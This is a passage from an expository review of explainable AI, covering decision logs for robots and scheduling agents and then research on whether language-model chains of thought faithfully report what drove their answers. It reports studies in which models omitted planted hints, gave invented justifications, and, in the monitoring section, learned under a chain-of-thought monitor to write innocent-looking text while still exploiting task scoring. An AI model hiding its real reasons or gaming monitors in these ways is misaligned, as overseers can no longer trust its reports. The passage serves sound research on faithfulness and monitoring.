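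A contrastive question narrows this list. For "why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?", the algorithm finds the point in the tree where the two options separate and drops everything above it. Both cards lead to kitchen coffee, so the factors about Ann, the shop and the kitchen disappear. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The algorithm also drops the conditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person is asking about the first action that surprised them.

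If the person doesn't name an alternative in the question, the algorithm works out the answer for every alternative the agent could have started on instead, and keeps any factor that appears in at least one answer. In the coffee example, one alternative is going to the shop, which brings back all six factors. Shortening the explanation therefore depends on knowing which alternative the person has in mind.

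The hospital robot example shows what a bare tree can leave out. The robot's two routes separate directly below the goal of reaching the laboratory. The main corridor was available, because the robot could have waited at the door, so the algorithm would report that the robot preferred the service corridor without mentioning the lock, and the nurse would learn nothing. The preference can be traced to the locked door only if the log includes the 9 and the 6 that produced it, which are in the decision record's options field. Winikoff notes that designers can add such details to the tree.

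He measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees with at least 20 nodes each. The median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length once full explanations exceeded about 10 factors.

Winikoff then tried both forms of explanation on people recruited online. They read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. He analysed 104 of 161 responses, after discarding 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust.

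People trusted both machines more after contrastive explanations than after full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations and between 3 and 3.2 with full ones. But people who received no explanation scored 3.33 and 3.5, which was not significantly different from either group. In two of the six situations, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read the full explanation. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two.

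One of the situations where readers preferred the full version suggests why. The contrastive explanation covered only why the robot had used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Readers who had never thought of tossing it got an answer to a question they wouldn't have asked. The machines in the study were behaving properly, so more trust was the right result. The study did not test whether such explanations help people notice a machine's mistakes.

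### An architecture for hazardous places

A log is useful only if the relevant information reaches it. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, where workers and regulators both need to check the decisions. All sensor data and commands go through a central unit. There, a BDI agent makes the decisions, and a separate explainer stores what the agent knew and which event triggered which plan. Components may also exchange data directly, as long as the central unit receives a copy. The design restricts machine learning to narrow jobs such as recognising objects in camera images.

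In one example, a rover measures radiation at a series of waypoints among steel drums. It sets off for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If an operator asks why it went to C rather than B, the explainer retrieves the obstacle and the rule against collisions from its store.

A safety inspector is more likely to ask about things that haven't happened, such as "why can't you go to waypoint X?" The log has no entry for that, so the explainer makes the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, notes which condition blocks the plan, and reports that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. An inspector could test a set of forbidden instructions this way in a simulator before anyone attaches the software to a real rover. Existing software can also check mathematically whether a BDI agent's program will always respect a given property.

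The proposal is only a design, as has been common in this field. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers published over about a decade and found that many were conceptual, lacked an evaluation or dealt with fairly simple situations.

### From explaining to justifying

The nurse can learn from the decision record why the robot took the service corridor, but not whether it should have. Langley illustrates the difference with a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, but takes care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he justifies this by saying that his friend's life was in danger and that this mattered more than traffic laws.

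Langley says a system has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society, both laws and informal customs, as far as possible. It has justified agency if it also explains its actions in terms of those norms. For the hospital robot, this would mean recording norms alongside the goal. Suppose robots must stay out of the service corridor at mealtimes. The record would then include the rule, its importance, the importance of an urgent sample and the fact that the robot broke the rule to save 3 minutes. A supervisor could accept or reject that trade, which she couldn't do if the record included only travel times.

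Langley hypothesizes that any system with both explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency, because it can treat norms as additional goals. He stresses that this is an empirical claim, since his definitions make both abilities necessary for justified agency but don't guarantee that they are sufficient. Norms might differ from goals in ways that matter, because their importance can depend on circumstances and a mitigating factor can make a violation more acceptable without making it less serious. He suggests testing the hypothesis by adding each ability to the same agent separately, then combining them and checking whether the agent gives acceptable justifications, for instance in simulated city driving. He doesn't report such a test in the paper.

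A recent program for scheduling nurses comes close to what he describes, on a small scale. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) give it twenty policies, most of them nurses' preferences. The program may break a policy, but doing so adds penalty points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, and ignoring a preference adds 3. The program looks for the schedule with the lowest total.

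The program answers questions by solving the problem again, without consulting a log. When someone asks why Zelda has 3 February 2024 off, it forbids that day off, looks for the best remaining schedule and reports which policies that schedule violates. Here it would violate Zelda's preference for Saturdays off. This explanation is enough for Zelda because the real schedule violates no policies. The emergency driver's defence is harder to produce this way, because he broke the law and has to show that the alternative was worse. The program would have to compare the penalties on both sides, but its explanations list only the violations in the alternative.

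Another example shows a risk of working out the reason afterwards. Howard has no recorded preferences, and someone asks why he isn't on the day shift on 8 February. The program puts him on that shift and searches for a schedule, but the search doesn't finish within the 5-second limit. The program then takes the latest schedule it has found, in which Yanni has to work a night shift against her wishes. The explanation states that all possible schedules with Howard on that shift would violate some policy, which an interrupted search can't establish. If a schedule without violations exists, the original choice was arbitrary and the answer about Yanni is wrong. A note at the end warns that other schedules might violate different policies, but it doesn't mention that one might violate none.

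Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said each explanation made sense straight away, and five wanted more information about Howard. A survey this small is weak evidence about other users.

### Whether a machine has reasons at all

Philosophers disagree about whether the robot itself had reasons for its route or only its designers did. On Baum and colleagues' functional account, a system reasons if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information, whether or not it is aware of anything. By this standard, both the route planner and the software that left April off the shortlist have reasons, though only the planner keeps a readable record of them.

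Three of the same philosophers defend the idea in a later paper, *The Reasons of AI Systems* (Schmidt, Baum and colleagues). They argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons and reasoning, and defend this claim against four objections. Their first premise is that AI systems serve people very well, and that this is why people use them. Baum and colleagues' earlier paper suggests how this premise could support the conclusion that AI systems have reasons. On that account, a system that works well responds to the facts that favour an action, across many situations and not by luck.

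In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), Eva Schmidt, a co-author of both papers, discusses the philosopher Helen Steward's idea of two-way powers. A person standing at an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or not, whereas a fragile glass breaks whenever something strikes it hard enough. Schmidt finds it plausible that current AI systems lack two-way powers. She does not conclude that they lack reasons, but a sceptic who thinks that acting for a reason requires the ability to hold back would, and would say that the robot's record lists causes rather than reasons.

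Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses a different test, based on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. An AI system can count as a rational agent if it can take part in giving and asking for reasons, and the complexity of a neural network does not rule this out. The hospital robot would meet half of this test, because it can give the nurse reasons when she asks but never asks her for any.

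Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, asks which mental states it is useful to attribute to machines, leaving aside whether machines really have them. He relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Anyone who assumes that a chess program wants to win and knows the rules can predict its next move fairly well. Tracing the electrons in the computer would be more accurate but would take too long.

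Zerilli applies this to a neural network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Facts such as age and number of prior arrests serve as beliefs about the prisoner, the generalisations it learned in training as standing beliefs, and assigning a risk score as a desire. He argues that an explanation in these terms is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, as long as it is short and predicts the network's outputs at least as well as human officials' explanations predict their own decisions. We don't scan councillors' brains to find out why they banned tall buildings, so he sees little sense in holding a machine that does the same job to a radically different standard.

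This argument helps with systems that keep no record, but the explanations it allows are less informative than a record. A second hospital robot might avoid the main corridor whenever the door is locked, without comparing any times. As long as a locked door always means a 5-minute wait, both robots take the same routes, and the same beliefs and desires predict both. When the wait is only 1 minute, the first robot takes the main corridor and the second still makes the detour. Their decision records would have shown this difference before their routes differed. Inferring a system's aims from its behaviour alone always has this problem, because different aims can produce the same behaviour.

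### How recording fails

A record can be accurate and still omit what determined a decision. Suppose the hospital adds a neural network that predicts crowding and removes busy routes before the planner compares them. One morning the door is open, but the network removes the main corridor. The record shows the service corridor as the only option, chosen because it had the shortest total time. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that a component is hard to explain if it operates separately from the parts that decide and explain.

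An engineer can catch this by replaying the decision. She gives a separate copy of the planner the recorded beliefs and checks whether it makes the recorded choice. Given an open door and a 4-minute main corridor, the copy chooses the main corridor, so something outside the record must have changed the original choice. Replay is less useful if the network supplies an entry in the record. If it estimated the 5-minute wait at the door, the copy will reproduce the detour, but the record still won't explain why the estimate was 5 minutes. Langley's ban on opaque policies would avoid this problem but exclude many of today's most capable systems. Agents built on language models often write a chain of thought before they act, which looks like a decision record but may not show what caused the action.

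The labels in a record can also be wrong about what a learned component detects. A rover's image classifier may have an output its designers named "obstacle" that responds to dark patches on the floor. When a shadow sets it off, the log shows an obstacle, and the rover gives a sensible explanation for avoiding one. Reading the code won't reveal the mistake. *Making AI Intelligible* argues that, for machines as for people, we don't find out what an internal state is about by examining the architecture. Somebody has to compare the log entries with what was in front of the rover. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that the rover send the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle along with its explanation. A picture of bare floor would expose the error, and a collection of such pictures would show what the classifier responds to. Baum and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a system's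 concepts might be so unlike ours that no human word fits them, though they cite doubts about whether this idea makes sense.

Finally, a record may be complete and accurate but too long for anyone to use. Replaying the record won't reveal this, because every entry is correct. The problem shows only in how people respond to the explanation. Winikoff's participants, for example, were less confident after reading full explanations than after reading none. He suspects that explanations which are too long or complex reduce trust, though his study did not isolate length from other causes. He also asked participants how well they understood the machines, but people can feel that they understand a machine without being able to predict what it will do. In 2017, Langley and colleagues suggested a more objective measure, testing whether people who have questioned an agent can predict its behavior in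 new situations.

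## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons drove its answer

Unlike a route planner, a language model has no explicit goal, options or criterion to log. It gives its reasons as text, either in a chain of thought written before the answer or in a self-explanation, its account to the user of why it gave that answer. The stated reasons may be faithful, meaning they drove the answer, or merely plausible.

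### Reasons learned by imitation

A program can give convincing reasons without having any. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built one for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. Sixty people played the game, which paused for 10 seconds after each move so that they could record aloud why they had made it. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these explained moves to train a neural network of a kind common in machine translation. The network turns the board position and the latest move into an explanation like the players' own.

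Two versions of the network generated different explanations for the same move to the right. One took only the squares around the frog as input, and its explanation was that it had to go right to avoid cars to the left and in front. The explanation from the other, which took the whole board as input, was that a more central position left more time to react to cars from either side.

Ehsan and colleagues call such a text a rationale, meaning an explanation that justifies an action the way a person would. They acknowledge that it need not reveal how the agent decided. The network that writes the text plays no part in choosing the action, and it would also produce a rationale for an action picked at random.

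*Automated Rationale Generation* reports two user studies. In the first, 128 people watched five videos of the frog making a move. Each video came with three explanations: the best one a player had given for that move, one from the network, and one picked at random from the players' explanations. People rated whether each explanation gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's explanations scored better than the random ones on all four, but worse than the best human ones. In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. The whole-board version gave more confidence to 48 of them, and the other version to 15. Similar majorities wanted explanations in the whole-board style from a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

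Human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no artificial agent whose decisions the explanations could report correctly or incorrectly. One participant judged the explanations by whether he or she would have given the same reasons. The ratings show that the network's explanations are plausible, which is all the researchers set out to show.

A language model has learned from human writing how people justify their choices, so it could produce reasons by imitating those justifications. But the same network generates both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could also draw on whatever produced the answer. Researchers have to test whether it does.

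### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Suppose the hospital replaces its robot's planner with a language model. The model reads a report on the doors and writes three steps: the main corridor takes 4 minutes plus a 5-minute wait, which makes 9; the service corridor takes 6; and 6 is less than 9. It then picks the service corridor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions that such a text has to meet to be faithful:

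1. Causal relevance: every step has to matter. If someone changes "the service corridor takes 6 minutes" to "the service corridor does not take 6 minutes" and the model still picks it, that step was idle.
2. Causal dependence: the answer has to come from the reasoning. The three steps could all be correct while the model really picks the service corridor because the prompt mentions that the porters prefer it.
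3. Completeness: the text has to disclose every factor that was critical to the answer. If a note about wet floors in the main corridor also tipped the decision, the model has to mention it.
4. Soundness: the steps have to follow the proper standards for reasoning of that kind, such as logic or the law.

The fourth condition, soundness, fits badly with the others. If the model adds 4 and 5, gets 8 and acts on the 8, then a chain of thought containing the wrong sum accurately reports what happened. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Soundness is better kept separate, since it concerns whether to follow the model's advice, not whether the model has reported its reasons.

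A simplified account can be faithful if it identifies the important causes and shows how they led to the answer. The conditions don't require it to describe every internal computation.

### Planting a hint

The simplest test is to plant a reason in the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model answers C only when the hint is there, the hint changed its answer, and a complete chain of thought would mention it.

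Barez and colleagues recount early tests in which models often failed to mention what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts containing example multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a separate test, Chua and Evans found acknowledgement rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's specialised training in reasoning.

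DeepSeek-R1's two scores show how much the result depends on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives more recent figures, based on about 10,000 answers that a hint had influenced. A language model acting as judge found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of the chains of thought. The rate ranged from 35.5% for hints that the paper classes as "consistency" to 79.4% for "unethical" hints. For sycophancy hints, which invite a model to agree with someone, it was 53.9%. When an automated pipeline based on text patterns replaced the judge, the sycophancy rate rose to 97.3%, the highest of any type. A pattern search may count a passing mention of the user's opinion as an acknowledgement that the opinion settled the answer.

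*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests overstate the problem because they treat an incomplete chain of thought as a false one. It samples many chains of thought for the same question and measures how the chance that at least one acknowledges the hint grows with the number of samples. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, reached nearly 90% with 16 samples, far higher than with one. For two other models, it rose more slowly and stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

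This suggests that a model sometimes omits a hint because it had several things it could mention and chose others. But the nurse reads one chain of thought, not 16. If a porter's remark in the prompt decided the robot's route and the chain of thought mentions only travel times, she will expect the same route tomorrow, when the prompt no longer includes the remark. The objection helps explain why a model omits a hint, but the omission is just as misleading.

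A high score on a hint test is weaker evidence that a model's stated reasons are faithful than a low score is that they are unfaithful. A model that always acknowledges planted hints may still write steps that had no effect on its answer, or leave out other influences.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also test directly whether a step in the chain of thought affects the answer. They delete, reword or negate the step, let the model continue from the edited text and check whether its answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lanham and colleagues in which a model was working out the square root of 144. The model still answered 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted, so the step seemed to have little effect.

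Language models often have several ways to reach the same answer. A model may remember the square root of 144, calculate it and recognise a similar problem from its training data, all at the same time. If editing the stated reasons blocks one of these routes, another can still produce the answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a deleted step had no effect in the original run. A changed answer can also mislead, because the edited text may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves unpredictably.

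A chain of thought can help a model even when the meaning of the text doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models, once allowed to produce meaningless filler such as a row of dots, solved problems they had previously failed. In other work, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. In such cases the extra text gives the model more room to compute, so a test showing that a model needs its chain of thought does not show that it follows the reasoning written there.

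One kind of failure is visible without editing the model's written reasoning. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in the next step without correcting itself. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the right one must have come from something the text leaves out.

### Comparing the text with internal activations

Examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, is a more direct way to find its reasons than observing how hints and edits affect its output. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its activations indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8.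 In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done so, it described the method taught at school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early a model's final answer can be read from its activations. They tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from the first part of a chain of thought:

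- A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read the answer from the activations.
- Forced answering, in which the researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once.
- A second language model, which reads only the text so far and reports whether the first has settled on an answer.

On relatively easy questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the second model could predict the answer. Meanwhile, the first model kept generating text as though it were still working out the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, as expected if the first model were using the text to reach its answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper's measure of the mismatch was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS,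 which scored 0.435 on the easy questions and 0.227 on the hard ones.

The results show that a chain of thought is more likely to have driven the answer when the question is hard for the model. On easy questions, the written reasons may still be true even if they didn't drive the answer. For example, a model may recall that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy and then give the correct medical grounds, though these played no part in its recall. The results also suggest that some of the text is a genuine sign of doubt, because backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's confidence.

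Probe results need careful interpretation, however. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, fed a model its own analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. Probes of its activations could detect whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading. This is less of a concern in Boppana and colleagues' experiment, because the probe could identify the answer before a reader of the text could.

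To get causal evidence, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its answer changes. Li and colleagues removed the signal their probe had used to detect the step of identifying a flaw, and the model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code. Removing random signals changed 5 to 11 verdicts. The difference is suggestive but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to Barez and colleagues, the more detailed methods of this kind scale poorly to large models and long texts.

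### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests also only work on models whose answers hints can change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hints change stronger models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure. They propose testing instead whether reading a model's explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if the explanation faithfully describes how the model decides.

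In the test, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives the question, the answer and a description of a new patient who differs slightly from the first, perhaps only in age. It predicts what the first model will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers for the new patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

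Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalised simulatability gain (NSG). It compares how often predictors are right with and without the explanation:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the explanations raise accuracy by 9 percentage points out of a possible 30. The NSG is therefore 9 / 30 = 0.30, which means that the explanations reduce the number of errors by 30%. An NSG of 1 means that explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative value means that they make predictions worse.

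The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In six of the datasets, each pair was two real records that differed in at most two features. Earlier studies had often inserted random words or changed one feature alone, which can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Five language models served as predictors.

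Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate. The NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger models had higher NSGs within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

The NSG varied widely between subjects. Across all the models, it was 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the predictors did worse with Gemma 3 12B's explanations than with no explanation, for an NSG of −30.4%.

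The paper also counts explanations as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading them. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The count may include predictions that would have been wrong even without the explanation.

In one such failure, GPT-5.2 was asked about a self-driving car that could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle cannot account for both choices. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Repeated runs with two other models indicated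 that random variation in their answers accounted for less than half of the overall shortfall.

Elsewhere, when the task was to predict someone's income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and the failures did not look like attempts to hide prejudice.

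### How much of the gain comes from the model itself

An explanation might help a predictor just by offering sensible reasons for the answer, whichever model wrote them. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. If self-explanations helped only in this way, the substitutes would work equally well. The table shows the NSG for each family, averaged over its top three models.

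| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanations | Explanations from outside models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers when the case was changed so that the employee had been there longer and was better educated. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's new answer when they had that model's own explanation, and were wrong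 when they had the other's.

The margin is consistent but small. Outside explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no information about the other model except its answer. Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict far too many changes in the answer. Without explanations, one of them predicted a change in 35% of the cases where there was none, and an explanation roughly halved this error. The test therefore mostly measures information that any competent model could supply by giving sensible reasons for the answer. Only the remaining few points suggest that a model can report something about itself that an outsider can't, and they don't show whether it has special access to its own workings.

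### Useful information but not sufficient evidence

Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information about how models decide and that people should not discard them. Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to establish how a model reached its answer, and that anyone who relies on one should test it and publish the results. These conclusions are compatible, although the papers' titles suggest a conflict.

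They also concern partly different texts. Mayne and colleagues mainly tested explanations addressed to the user. Chains of thought from the Qwen 3 models helped the predictors less than these explanations did. The chains of thought averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant part.

An average gain is weak evidence about any one explanation. Even with GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors were wrong 18% of the time. A hospital could use such explanations to get a sense of what information a model tends to use, but a doctor deciding about one patient can't tell whether the explanation she has is misleading. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models in situations that gave them no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and it is unknown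 whether the results hold when they have one.

Good predictions don't guarantee a faithful explanation either. If the wait at the door never changes, the explanation "I take the fastest route" would perfectly predict the route of the hospital robot that simply avoids locked doors, but it would still be false. Pairs of questions drawn from real data are realistic, so they may rarely include the unusual combinations that would distinguish two such rules.

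Many researchers assume that a chain of thought reflects what the model computed. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that feature chains of thought, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. The share was 40% among medical papers, though the sample was small (14 of 35).

Defenders of chain of thought argue that on hard tasks the model cannot reach its answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the text is part of the computation. Boppana and colleagues' results on science questions support this. Barez and colleagues largely accept the point, but argue that whether the written reasoning actually produces the answer may depend on the prompt, so researchers have to check faithfulness task by task.

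Another objection is that people also rationalise, so the standard is unfair. Zerilli argued similarly when he compared neural networks with councillors. Barez and colleagues give three replies. In critical professions, people can check a person's account against documents and other evidence. Training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to separate what it says from what it thinks, and people don't normally undergo such training. And it is acceptable to inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain. The last reply relies on more than current methods can deliver, because the detailed ones scale poorly. But the first is strong, and it supports their practical advice to trust a chain of thought more when someone has checked it against other evidence.

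### Faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor

Some people use chains of thought only to monitor a model for one kind of behaviour, such as cheating on a task or giving in to a user's opinion. The monitor, which can be a person or a second model, needs only enough text to detect that behaviour, not a complete account of the model's reasons. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who found that chains of thought could reveal when AI agents were exploiting flaws in how their tasks were scored. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward in training, the agents learned to write innocent-looking text while continuing to cheat.

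Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor need separate evidence, and offer a case study in each direction. The first uses the analyses of security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and the reference answer, but for the main model they were right only 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It once unanimously accepted a claim that null characters in text would cause a memory overflow, although the functions all stop at the same null character. So a monitor can fail for lack of skill even when it has all the information it needs.

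In the second case study, hints from an authority changed some of a model's answers to factual questions. A monitor reliably separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the model's activations could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. The monitor's success therefore did not establish whether the model's stated reasons drove its answers.

Neither study is conclusive. In the first, the evidence that the chains of thought were faithful is the borderline result from changing the activations. In the second, a simple rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so reading the reasoning may have added nothing. Still, the two properties are clearly different, and the jury's mistakes suggest that a second model won't always correctly interpret what the first one discloses.

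Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so developers often train models to reason in fewer words, which could remove steps that a reader needs. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models using three such methods and measured the faithfulness and monitorability of their chains of thought. One method cuts the model off at a fixed length, another sets a target length in the prompt, and the third rewards answers that are shorter than others to the same problem.

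Faithfulness, measured by the NSG of the chain of thought, fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In the worst cases, training shortened the chains of thought by around 70% and cut the NSG from 38.4% to about 21%. However, another model's chains of thought became 65% shorter while its NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Changes in the NSG were only weakly related to changes in length, and much more closely related to how consistently the model answered when asked the same question again.

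The diabetes questions show why consistency matters. Before training, one model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its NSG on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Because the model's answers varied, no explanation could have let a predictor guess them all correctly. But in its chains of thought, the model still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, with no sign that its answers no longer reliably followed it.

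The chains of thought remained mostly useful to a monitor after the training. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models cues about what a user wanted to hear, or added a sentence to a medical question stating that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor that read only the chain of thought then had to judge whether the cue had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the cues about as often in the shortened texts as in the originals, presumably because admitting to following a colleague's opinion takes one sentence, whereas explaining a diagnosis takes many. The monitor did worse only when training had made the text far shorter than what the same model wrote before.

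## Training a language model to report what drove its answers

Running a model with and without a hint shows whether the hint changed its answer. This can expose an unfaithful explanation, and researchers can also train the model to report the result when asked.

Suppose the language model that plans the hospital robot's routes reads a porter's remark in favour of the service corridor and picks that corridor. An engineer deletes the remark and runs the model again, and it picks the main corridor. She now knows the correct answer to the question "If the remark were removed, how would your answer change?", which is "I would choose the main corridor." She can fine-tune the model on thousands of such question-and-answer pairs, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. If the training works, the model will also answer correctly about remarks she has never tested.

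### Obtaining the correct answers by experiment

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train an explainer model to answer three types of question about a fixed target model. They obtain the correct answers for training from an experiment or an automatic procedure. The explainer can start as a copy of the target or as a different model.

One type of question concerns input ablation, removing part of the input to see what changes. The researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and ran the target, the small open model Qwen3-8B, with and without it. The explainer reads the question and the hint and has to state whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers trained the explainer on 12,642 questions and tested it on another 1,395.

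Another type concerns activation patching, which means copying some of a model's activations from one run into another. For example, the target completes "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a short list of countries. The researchers also run it on "Rome is the capital of" and copy its activations for one word, from one group of layers (the successive stages of its processing), into the Paris run. If the answer switches from France to Italy, the copied activations caused the change. The explainer receives these activations, inserted as if they were a word in its prompt, and has to predict the outcome.

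The remaining type concerns internal features, which are patterns in the activations that appear with particular kinds of text. For example, "city names" is a good description of a pattern that is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". The researchers took features of Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, from a public collection in which a language model had already described each one. The explainer receives the pattern and must produce the description. These labels are weaker than the other two kinds because they describe what a pattern responds to, not whether it affected any answer. They are also noisy. When a person examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had scored zero, faulty or ambiguous labels accounted for 43.5% of the failures, and clear mistakes by the explainer for only about 27%.

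For patching and ablation, the table shows how often explainers correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be. Each target had two trained explainers, one that started as a copy of the target and one that started as a copy of the other model.

| Experiment | Target | Copy of the target, trained | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
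| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |

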